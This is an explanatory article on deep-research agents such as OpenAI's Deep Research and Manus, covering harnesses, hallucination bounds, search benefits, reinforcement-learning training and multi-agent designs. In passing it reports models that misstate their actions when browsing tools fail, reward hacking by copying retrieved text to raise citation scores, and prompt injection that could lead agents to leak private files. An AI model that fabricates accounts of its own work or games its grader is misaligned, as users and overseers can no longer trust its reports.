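# Deep-research agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research and Manus: what they promise and how their reliability is assessed

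## What is a deep-research system?

A deep-research system is an AI agent that takes a question, searches and reads many web sources over many steps, and returns a cited report or a checked answer. A run lasts minutes or sometimes hours. In February 2025, OpenAI added a feature named deep research to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a tool that works for 5 to 30 minutes, draws on hundreds of online sources and writes a report with citations. Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have comparable products, and *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training such agents, treats them all as one category. Deep Research, capitalized and without a company's name in front, usually means OpenAI's version.

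The other product that made the idea widely known is Manus. According to the news report *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), Manus launched in March 2025 as a platform that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its makers call it a general agent because research is only part of what it does.

"Research" here means finding and combining what other people have already published; the systems run no experiments. In the survey *Deep Research of Deep Research*, Yipeng Yu (2026) complains that "deep research" has no unified definition, then proposes a very broad one that includes any AI built on language models that helps people discover and solve problems, up to and beyond the level of the best human scientists. More usefully, the survey arranges the work on a scale from search through review to research proper, and separates work done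 on the internet from work that needs a simulation or a laboratory. The commercial products mostly do search and review on the internet. OpenAI's announcement makes a similar distinction, calling the synthesis of existing knowledge "a prerequisite for creating new knowledge".

### From language model to agent

At the centre of every such system is a large language model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines it as "a machine for continuing text", which is accurate and worth taking literally. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next; software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure. In the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, written θ, so as to make this sum as small as possible over an enormous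 body of text:

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

Each term is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence that resembles the training text can score as well as a true one. As a result, a language model will sometimes produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact.

A language model can only generate text, so it needs tool calls to open a web page or run a search. To make a tool call, the model writes a short piece of text in an agreed format, such as the name of a search tool followed by the search terms. Software outside the model recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model receives next. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the same arrangement in programming tools, where the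 surrounding software repeatedly gives the model the current state of the work, detects tool calls in its output, executes them and returns the results until the task counts as complete.

The repetition matters more than the tools, because a system without a loop answers once and stops. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) classes such a system as a generator rather than an agent. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searches, toward a goal, where each choice can depend on earlier results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent does this with "little to no human oversight". This matters for reliability because a mistake partway through may go unnoticed.

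Both the loop and the cited answer existed before 2025. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages in a text-only browser, then write a paragraph-length answer with references. In the main tests, the model could take at most 100 actions before answering. The references were included so that graders could check quoted passages instead of researching each question themselves. AutoGPT, an open-source program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, was more autonomous. It had GPT-4 split a user's goal into sub-tasks and work through them using web browsing and files, but it was prone to endless loops and invented facts.

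The harness is the software around the model, meaning its tools, memory, instructions and limits. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long search soon produces more than fits, so much of the harness's work is selecting what the model reads. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components and illustrates them with an imaginary research agent. That agent's harness stores a search plan and a list of sources, and lets the agent open pages, extract text from PDFs and write notes. Standing instructions tell the agent to prefer primary sources and flag conflicting evidence. The agent searches and reads automatically but needs the user's approval to sign in to a site or submit a form. The harness retries pages that fail to load, stops the run at a time limit,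 and checks that the cited pages support the final claims. Testing is needed to show how well commercial products perform that last check.

The harness can change the result a great deal. CORE-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, that asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with a harness made for the purpose, but only 6.7% with AutoGPT's general-purpose harness. A benchmark score therefore describes a model and a harness together, and if a company changes either one, its product is no longer the system that evaluators tested. Most of the evidence for this comes from programming agents, and Gertler and colleagues treat the extension of their scheme to other kinds of work as a hypothesis. The harness probably matters in web research too,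 since so much there depends on which pages it gives the model.

### One question, four systems

Suppose an official in a town with cold winters wants to know whether the town should replace its forty diesel buses with electric ones.

A search engine returns links, each with a title, an address and a snippet. The results might include a manufacturer's brochure, a newspaper story about another town's trial and a ministry's page on grants. The official has to choose and read the pages, and notice unaided that the brochure's range figure comes from a test in mild weather.

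A chatbot with search does some of that work. It runs a query or two, reads a few results, and within seconds writes a couple of paragraphs with a few links, saying that electric buses cost more to buy and less to run, that cold weather shortens their range, and that grants may cover part of the price. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) calls this a short-horizon setting, in which the system typically answers directly from what it retrieves. If the first results are brochures, the answer will probably repeat them.

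A deep-research system would investigate the same question step by step. It might begin with purchase prices, move on to winter trials, find one in which the buses covered far less distance than advertised, and then search for the reason. If it found that the power drawn by the heating was to blame, it might look for buses with separate heaters. After dozens or hundreds of such steps, it writes a report of several pages, with sections on cost, range, charging and grants and a citation for each claim. OpenAI describes the difference between its ordinary chatbot and deep research as that between "a quick summary" and "a well-documented, verified answer". The official can easily see that the report has citations, but it is much harder to tell whether anything in it deserves to be called "verified", and a longer report takes longer to check.

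Manus could write that report too. It could also put the prices into a spreadsheet, write and run a program that compares costs over twelve years, turn the result into slides for the council, and fill in a request for a quotation on a manufacturer's website. Manus' *Welcome* page says it can do all this because it has a virtual computer with internet access, a file system that persists between steps, and the freedom to install software. E2B, which supplies those virtual computers, lists among the agent's tools a Chromium browser, terminal commands, and tools to create, edit and delete files. The official can catch an error in a report before acting on it, but if Manus submits a form with the wrong number of buses, the error has already reached the manufacturer.

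In practice the boundaries are less clear than the example suggests. OpenAI's system runs Python code to analyse data and draw graphs, as well as reading and writing. OpenAI at first kept action on websites in a separate product, Operator, which Deccan Herald's *OpenAI unveils AI tool that can do research online* describes as able to shop for groceries or book a restaurant table. By July 2025 deep research was also available with a visual browser inside ChatGPT agent, which can act on websites too. Conversely, a Manus user can ask only for a report, and Manus then does the job of a deep-research system. The user's request and the resulting output are often a better guide than the product's name to whether a system is doing deep research.

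### Short answers and long reports

The official's question has no single correct answer. Two competent consultants could recommend opposite things and both do good work. If the official had instead asked how many electric buses Oslo had in service at the end of 2023, finding out might take a long search through operators' reports, but the answer would be one number. An evaluator who already had that number could check an answer against it.

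In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "deep search", which looks for a specific fact, from "deep research", which combines many sources into a long analytical report. In their formal description, both kinds of agent have the same three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. A deep-search agent then outputs an answer with the evidence for it, while a deep-research agent writes a report r from the pool of documents D it gathered in response to a question q, so that r = f(q, D).

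Marking r is harder than marking a number because there is no correct report to compare it with. Yu and colleagues propose three measures instead: how well the documents support the report, G(r, D); whether the report is consistent across its sources, C(r, D); and how completely it does what the user asked, U(r, q). They require all three at once. A report on the buses might be accurate in every sentence and still be useless to the council because it leaves out the cost of the chargers. G(r, D) checks the report only against the documents the agent collected, not whether those documents are reliable, so a report that faithfully repeats an inflated figure from a brochure gets full credit for it.

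The two kinds of agent also make different mistakes. In Yu and colleagues' scheme, an agent looking for a single fact tends to fail by stopping too early, relying on snippets without opening the page, or following an irrelevant path. An agent writing a report may pass over a contradiction between sources and use whichever it found first, or drift from the user's request as the material piles up. It may also lack evidence for a section required by the outline and fill it from the model's training, which produces a hallucination in an otherwise documented text. The official would find that last mistake especially hard to spot, since the invented paragraph looks like the ones around it.

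Checking an agent's answer against a known one has limits. As Yu and colleagues point out, an agent can reach the right result by invalid reasoning, and a wrong result gives little indication of where the search went wrong. But the marking takes little effort and is seldom disputed, while grading a report requires judgement, either from a person or from another language model working through a list of criteria.

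Users need both quick answers and long reports, often from the same product. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) places deep-research agents on a spectrum from quick factual lookup to long autonomous synthesis, and observes that their designs are converging. But evidence about one end of the spectrum does not necessarily apply to the other. When OpenAI launched Deep Research, it announced record scores on two public benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. Both consist of questions with short, known answers, whereas the company was offering its customers comprehensive reports. A high score on such a test is good evidence that a system can find information, but weaker evidence that a long report would be complete, balanced and faithful to its sources.

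## Why does a language model need to search the web?

A language model with no tools could write the official's report on electric buses in under a minute, and much of it would probably be right. Its errors and gaps would have several unrelated causes, some in the training data and others in how developers train and grade models.

### What the training data leaves out

Developers stop collecting training data some time before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, 2026, and gives June as the end of the model's knowledge. The model was therefore at least two months out of date at release, and the gap grows for as long as people use it. If a ministry cut its grant for electric buses in August, the model would still have the old amount and might well present it as current.

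Other facts change faster than anyone could retrain a model. The price of diesel matters to the official's comparison, and a model trained yesterday would have yesterday's price at best. An agent has to open a live page to get the current price.

Much writing never enters the training data. Anthropic's web crawler doesn't access pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA test, or sites whose owners block crawlers. Anthropic also uses private datasets, so its training data may include some paid material, but almost certainly not a manufacturer's quotation to the town or the depot's repair records. A public web search won't find these either. The user has to upload the files or connect an account, which creates a new risk: instructions planted on a web page could lead the agent to send private material out. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one precaution. Once the model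 has used a connector, such as a link to the user's email, it can open only stored copies of web pages. This protects the email, but the pages may be out of date.

Even when a standalone model answers correctly, the official has no source to check the answer against. Training adjusts the numbers in the model but keeps no record of which document supplied which fact, so the model produces a reference the same way it produces any other text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, without web search. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. Two also placed the degree at Harvard or MIT, when it came from Carnegie Mellon. An agent that searches the web can at least cite a page it has opened.

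### Facts that appear only once

Language models can get rare facts wrong even when those facts are old, public and free. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

Someone who has read a thousand English sentences can form a new one correctly, but reading a thousand birthdays doesn't help them predict another person's, because birthdays have no pattern. Kalai and colleagues call facts like these arbitrary. In their simple model, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. Each training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". The training data contains no errors, so any errors the language model makes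 must have another cause.

Let S be the set of questions that the training data answers exactly once. The singleton rate is

sr = |S| / N

Counting the facts that appear only once in the training data helps estimate how often the model would encounter facts that never appeared there, even if it memorised every fact it saw. Alan Turing devised the method. Suppose a birdwatcher records every sighting in a wood, and a fifth of the sightings are of species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about one in five. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of further such statements would concern people whose birthday the model has never seen and can only guess.

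The theorem turns this into a lower bound on the base model's error rate, where a base model is one that has gone through only the first stage of training. Whatever method the developers use to train it, with probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the probability that the model outputs a wrong answer, |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and δ measures miscalibration. If the singleton rate is 20%, there are a hundred million training examples and the model is perfectly calibrated (δ = 0), the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so the error rate is at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1% in the same case. So the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is roughly the singleton rate. They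 use the round number in their own example, where 20% of birthday facts appear once and they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With only a million training examples, however, the third term grows to almost twelve points and the lower bound drops below 8%.

In this theorem, calibration concerns the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. The term δ is the gap between how often the model generates such answers and how often they occur in the training text. The first stage of training tends to close this gap. Its purpose is to reduce the training penalty L(θ), and if a gap remained, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce L(θ) further.

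A model that is allowed to abstain can avoid the bound. One that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because it is badly calibrated. If 5% of the training examples are "I don't know" and the model gives that answer 100% of the time, δ is 0.95 and the right-hand side of the inequality falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that would never hallucinate because it uses a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of the bound that did not allow "I don't know" as an answer. According to the later paper, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which developers can train further.

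But an honest "I don't know" still leaves the official without the number of electric buses in Oslo. A web search can find it. Once the harness has put an operator's report into the model's context, the answer is part of the text the model continues, so it no longer matters how often the training data mentioned it.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Further training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, and to some extent it does, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under that rule, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero, so training a model for high scores teaches it to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way, including Humanity's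 Last Exam, which OpenAI used to advertise Deep Research.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns it p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks first. OpenAI tested its models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and didn't answer about half of the questions. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each error lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4, out of a possible 100.

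An agent with a search tool can look up what it doesn't know instead of guessing or declining to answer. It may not do so if its training has rewarded quick guesses.

### Tests with search on and off

For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran the same factual tests with browsing and without it. The prompts came from two public collections. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or about specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's older model o3 listed the factual claims in each response, then checked them on the web in batches of ten. The charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show the share of claims that were false:

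| Model | Concepts, off → on | Objects, off → on | Biographies, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |

Search helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of the false claims for both o3 and GPT-5-thinking. On broad concepts it removed about a quarter for o3 and about a third for GPT-5-thinking. The argument about arbitrary facts would lead us to expect this, since a biography is full of dates, jobs and places that no one could work out from general knowledge.

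The test's figures have two limitations. The grader used the same web as the models, so a model could repeat a common online falsehood and the grader could mark it correct. OpenAI had also trained the GPT-5 models "to browse effectively", so their results don't show how much a browser would help a model without that training. Everyday requests were also harder than these prompts. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims on ordinary ChatGPT traffic were wrong even with browsing on.

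These models are now old. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports a rate below 1% with browsing in each of five fields, including law, tax and current news. The 2026 system cards are less useful for isolating the effect of search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tests conversations in which users had reported a factual error, but it compares different models rather than results with and without search. Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5.1 with and without tools, but the tools included running code as well as searching and opening pages, so a better score could come from a calculation. Anthropic also had to block websites that discuss the exam, because an agent with search could otherwise find the answers there.

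### Would a larger model make search unnecessary?

Larger models recall more facts. In OpenAI's SimpleQA test without the web, GPT-5-thinking-nano got 11% right, the mini version 22% and the full GPT-5-thinking 55%. OpenAI also found in 2026 that larger models tend to make fewer factual errors. Newer models recall more too. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right on a set of hard factual questions without search, against 41% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This trend might suggest that models will eventually stop needing search.

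The remaining gap is large. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test across 41 topics. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. Since the two shares can't add up to more than 1, it answered at most 78.5% of the questions correctly, and fewer if it abstained on any. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

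There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that larger models will be enough. The bound for arbitrary facts depends on how often the facts occur in the training data and not on the size of the model. A larger model trained on the same text still can't learn birthdays that the text leaves out. More data would supply some of them, but it can't include next month's grant rules or the depot's repair records. Better recall also doesn't give the reader a source.

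In OpenAI's biography test, the smallest GPT-5 model with browsing had a lower rate of false claims (2.1%) than the full GPT-5-thinking without it (3.7%). On broad concepts, however, the full model was already so accurate that browsing lowered its error rate by less than half a percentage point. The counter-view is therefore partly right, because search is becoming less necessary for avoiding errors about well-documented general knowledge. But people seldom commission long reports on textbook material. The official needs recent prices, local rules and the results of a few obscure winter trials, and for those a larger model is a poor substitute for search.

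### What search does not cure

A model can find the right page and still misread it. Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors about the outside world from errors about the text the user has supplied. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials, and no web page would have helped. A research agent makes a comparable mistake when it takes a figure from the wrong row of a table or adds up a column of costs incorrectly. In automated tests of model behaviour, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files and tool results significantly less often than earlier models.

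Search also can't correct an unreliable source. Kalai and colleagues list false statements in the training data as a cause of false output, and an agent searches the same web that developers took much of that data from.

Sometimes the search fails and the model answers anyway. OpenAI tested this by asking questions that needed browsing while the browsing tool was broken. It counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or the actions it had taken. By this measure, 61% of o3's responses were deceptive. OpenAI then gave GPT-5-thinking training tasks with disabled tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish, and the rate fell to 11%. Later models improved only slightly, with rates of 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2 when every browsing call returned an error. Kalai and colleagues expect the problem to persist as long as graders give no credit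 for admitting failure, because a guess after a failed search might still earn credit.

The wording of a request can make this worse. OpenAI removed images from prompts and then asked GPT-5.2 questions about them. When the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as only a single integer, 88.8% of the responses were deceptive, compared with 54% when the rules were looser. The test used images rather than web pages, but an official who asks a research agent for just the number of buses gives it equally little room to say that it couldn't find the number.

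## How does the system turn a question into a cited report?

A deep-research system turns a question into a report by repeating the agent's loop many times. Alibaba's Tongyi team, which released an open research agent, represents a whole run as a sequence in its *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025):

H_T = (τ_0, a_0, o_0, τ_1, a_1, o_1, …, τ_T, a_T)

Each τ is a thought, each a is an action such as a search, and each o is an observation, the text that a tool returns. The last action, a_T, is the final answer or report. In this basic form, the model does all its planning, note-taking and checking in its thoughts, with no separate part for any of them. Each thought depends on what came before, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

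### An invented run, from request to report

The official's question about electric buses can illustrate how the system turns a question into a cited report. Everything in this example run is invented, including the town, the web pages and the figures.

The official asks whether the town should replace its forty diesel buses. Before starting, the system asks about winter temperatures, how far each bus travels in a day, and anything the council has ruled out. The official replies that temperatures fall to −10 °C, that no bus travels more than 220 km in a day, and that the council wants no diesel equipment on the new buses. Fulford and Sun (2025), who helped build OpenAI's system, explained in *Deep Research in the OpenAI Forum* that it begins with questions because users wait a long time for a report and so should give as much detail as possible first. In that version, the ordinary chat model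 GPT-4o asked the questions, then passed the conversation to the research model. If neither model asks about daily distance, the research model has to guess it, and every comparison of range will depend on that guess, which the official may never see.

Next the agent writes a plan with headings for purchase price, winter range, chargers, grants and other towns' experience. The plan omits the depot's electricity supply, which might need an expensive upgrade. Because the agent will later check its progress against this plan, it may never correct the omission. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems. One of them, MS-Agent, writes its plan before searching the web, so the plan depends on the model's existing knowledge. A user can catch some omissions by reviewing the plan, and Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, describes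 an option that lets the user revise and approve it before the research begins.

The agent then searches for "electric bus winter range trial". The search returns a brochure, a newspaper story and a bus operator's report on a winter trial. A vaguer query might have returned mostly manufacturers' pages and left out the report. Judging only by titles and snippets, the agent opens the operator's report, which is the best of the three. Another run might have relied on the newspaper story and missed the original data. Fulford and Sun acknowledged that OpenAI's model sometimes struggled to tell authoritative sources from rumours. Since February 2026, OpenAI has let users restrict web searches to sites they trust and interrupt a run to redirect it.

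According to a table in the operator's report, the buses covered 300 km on a charge in mild weather. At −10 °C they covered 240 km with a diesel-burning heater and 170 km with an electric one. The agent writes the note "Range at −10 °C: 240 km" and adds the page's address. The number is right, but the note doesn't say that it applies to buses with diesel heaters, and the council has ruled out diesel.

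Systems make many mistakes at this stage. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled the output of each component in their three systems, components that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of samples. In a system called AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of samples. These counts include missing citations as well as unsupported statements, and the components ran on different models, so combining documents may not explain the whole difference. People can also mislead an agent on purpose. Google warns developers about prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page or file that the agent mistakes for instructions.

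After several searches, the agent compares its notes with its plan. It has nothing on grants, so it searches, finds last year's rules, then searches again and finds the current ones. Its note on winter range is incomplete but has a figure and a source, so the agent treats it as finished and doesn't search again.

The agent has to stop at some point. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training project in which a run ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a maximum number of actions. The Tongyi team allowed 128 tool calls per task in its tests, and Google's agent has a 60-minute limit. An agent that stops too early may fill the gaps in its research from its training when it writes. Google advises users to tell the agent to report missing figures as unavailable instead of estimating them. Agents can also stop too late: the developer Simon Willison quotes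 Anthropic as saying that early versions of its research agent searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

Finally the agent writes, "At −10 °C the buses cover 240 km, enough for the town's longest daily duty of 220 km." It cites the operator's report and recommends forty buses that charge overnight. The link works and the page contains the 240 km figure, so a quick check would find nothing wrong. But a bus with an electric heater would run out of charge 50 km before the end of that duty. The town would need chargers along the route or extra buses, which the agent's cost estimate leaves out.

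Some systems add citations while writing. Anthropic's system uses a separate agent to add them after the research is complete, according to the company's June 2025 article *How we built our multi agent research system*. That agent might well match the sentence about range to the correct page and still miss the problem with the heater. Hirsch and colleagues compare how agents pass information to each other to a game of telephone. In one of their examples, a search component invented a claim, and the next two agents faithfully passed it on into the final report.

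### Training a model to search

OpenAI used end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks to train a model to carry out these steps, instead of giving an ordinary model written instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, software scores the result, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. "End-to-end" means that the training covers the whole run, from the first thought to the final answer, instead of teaching query-writing and reading as separate skills.

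Fulford and Sun gave an example of a training question in which the model had to find a paper presented at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, between 2018 and 2023. The first two authors worked at Google Research, the third at New York University, and the last at both Google Research and Brown University. The model might write a program to collect the conference's papers, extract the authors' names and then look up where each one worked at the time. It had a simplified browser for searching, clicking and scrolling, and a Python environment for running code. The search is long, but software can check the answer, which is a single title.

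OpenAI's accounts include no formulas, but Jin and colleagues set out the objective for Search-R1 in full:

max_π E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL[π(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R)]

Here x is a question, R is the search engine, and y is the whole trajectory, including the text the search engine returned. E[r(x, y)] is the model's average reward. The second term measures how much the model π differs from a reference copy, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. The penalty helps keep training from changing the model so much that it loses other abilities.

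The reward itself is simple:

r(x, y) = EM(a_pred, a_gold)

EM, or exact match, equals 1 if the model's final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The model gets no separate credit for a sensible query or a careful reading of a page.

Training then has to work out which of the many choices in a run deserve credit for the final answer. The Tongyi team uses a version of a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each question several times. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average:

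Â_i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)

Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct run has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong run −0.25. Training makes the choices in the correct runs more likely and those in the wrong runs less likely. Over thousands of questions, useful searches should occur more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so the model learns to make them. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The team therefore removes questions that the model always or never solves.

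This method assigns credit coarsely, because every token the model wrote in a run gets the same advantage. A pointless search in a successful run is therefore reinforced as much as the decisive one, and a lucky guess as much as a well-researched answer. Since "I couldn't find out" scores zero, just like a wrong answer, the reward creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

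A trajectory also contains a lot of text that the model didn't write. Search-R1 leaves this text out of the calculation, a step known as masking. In the version that uses PPO, an older method that estimates advantages with a second model, training maximises

J(θ) = E[ (1/Σ_t I(y_t)) Σ_t I(y_t) · min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t) ]

For each token y_t, A_t is the advantage and ρ_t is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a fraction ε in one update. The mask I(y_t) equals 1 for tokens from the model and 0 for tokens from the search engine. Without the mask, training would treat retrieved text as if the model had written it, and make the model more likely to produce whatever passages appeared in successful runs. When Jin and colleagues trained the same model both ways, it averaged 43.1% correct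 across seven sets of factual questions with the mask and 34.3% without it.

Search-R1 also showed that a reward for correct answers can be enough to teach a model to search. The model's responses became shorter for about the first hundred training steps. After that, it called the search engine more and more often, although searching itself was not rewarded. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the experiments left out much of what makes the web difficult, such as brochures, broken pages and conflicting dates.

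The Tongyi team also trained on the real web and found its unreliability a serious problem. If a search service fails during a run, the run may score zero even though the model chose well, and the developers can't easily tell whether the service or the model was at fault. The team's software therefore stores earlier results, retries failed calls and can switch to a backup search service. Suitable questions are also scarce, so the team's software generates them. It links facts from the web into a network, turns part of the network into a question and makes the details vaguer so that the answer takes longer to find. The team concluded that good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of algorithm.

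### Why reports need another reward

The official's question has no answer key, so exact match can't score the report. Training only on short answers may also do little to help a model write one. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared open research models on four tests that require long answers. Search-R1, which was trained on short answers, averaged 14.9 points, while a similar-sized model without that training averaged 36.5 when given some retrieved pages. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second model came from a newer generation. Tongyi's agent, whose training also rewarded short answers, scored 50.0.

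Shao and colleagues replaced the answer key with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. Another language model judges how well the report y meets each criterion r_k and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is

S(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · JUDGE(r_k, y) / Σ_{k: w_k > 0} w_k

A rubric for the bus report might give a weight of 3 to stating the winter range for each type of heater, 2 to including the cost of chargers, and −2 to presenting a brochure's figure as a measured one. A report that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and commits the fault in the third scores (3 + 1 − 2)/5 = 0.4. The report from the invented run would lose most or all of the credit for the first criterion, but only because someone included that criterion in the rubric.

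Writing good criteria in advance is hard, so DR Tulu revises them during training. Before training starts, a language model runs a search on each question and writes initial criteria based on the results. Later it compares several of the agent's attempts and adds criteria for strengths or faults the rubric missed. The software drops any added criterion on which all attempts score the same, since such a criterion can't distinguish between them, and keeps the ones on which scores vary most.

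Some of the new criteria penalise reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the work better. For example, an agent can improve its citation score by copying retrieved text word for word, since a copied sentence always agrees with its source. A fixed rubric might reward this copying throughout training, but DR Tulu can add a criterion that penalises it once it appears.

Reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised DR Tulu's average on the four tests from 53.9 to 65.6. Those tests also grade answers with rubrics, so part of the gain may come from learning to write for that kind of grader. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method: a judge scores each finished report against set criteria, and software turns the scores into a reward. Both methods train the model to produce what the judge can recognise as good, but a judge that doesn't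 open the operator's report can't detect that 240 km was the wrong figure to use.

### One agent, many agents, or someone else's model

OpenAI built most of the skill into the model, a version of o3 trained for browsing and data analysis. The model plans, searches, reads and writes in a single loop, so it can change direction when a page contains something unexpected, and it has the user's original conditions in its context while it reads. But it has to work through the material in sequence and fit what it needs into one context window. Fulford and Sun said that a user who asks for research on 50 things might get only 10, because the context is limited.

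In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent makes a plan and starts several subagents that search at the same time. Each subagent has its own context window and returns only a condensed account of what it found. The design suits questions that split into independent parts. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the lead agent divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while a single agent searching one step at a time failed.

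On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by the model Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. The wording suggests a relative gain, such as a rise from 40 points to 76. According to Anthropic figures reported by the technology analyst firm Constellation Research, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, and some of the 90.2% may come from that extra work rather than from the division of labour. Anthropic attributes the success of such teams chiefly to the number of tokens they can use on a question.

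Delegation can also introduce errors. In the bus example, the lead agent might assign winter range to one subagent and costs to another. If it leaves out the council's ban on diesel, the first subagent has no basis for treating the two heaters differently and may report only the higher figure. The lead agent never reads the table, so it can't detect the omission. Willison also quotes Anthropic as saying that early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions.

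Manus instead built a harness around other companies' models, reportedly including Anthropic's Claude (VentureBeat, *You've heard of AI deep research tools*). In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Manus co-founder Ji (2025) attributes the choice to experience at an earlier startup, whose in-house models became obsolete as soon as GPT-3 appeared. Because Manus changes only what the model receives, it can release improvements in hours instead of weeks and switch to a better model when one becomes available. But it can't train new behaviors into the model, so it has to produce them with instructions, memory and restrictions on tools. Manus had rebuilt its framework four times by July 2025.

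Through one of those restrictions, Manus' software can block the model from choosing certain tools at a given moment, for instance to make it reply to a new message before doing anything else. Ji found that removing the tools' descriptions from the context worked worse, because the model became confused when earlier steps referred to the missing tools. Manus also leaves failed actions in the context so that the model is less likely to repeat them. Ji reports this from experience with the product and gives no measurements, so the post is better evidence of how Manus works than of how much each technique helps.

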